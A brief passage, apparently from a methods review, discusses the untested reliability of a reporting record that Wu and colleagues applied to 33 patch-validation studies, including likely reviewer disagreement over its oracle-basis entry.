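It is not yet known whether two people would fill in the record the same way. Wu and colleagues applied it to 33 studies and checked one another's entries, but they did not have different people code the same study blind, so they report no measure of agreement. They also have not tested whether the record improves decisions about patches. Software can log most of the entries about execution. Reviewers seem more likely to disagree about the oracle basis, because they have to judge whether the test writer and the patch writer could have made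 the same mistake.
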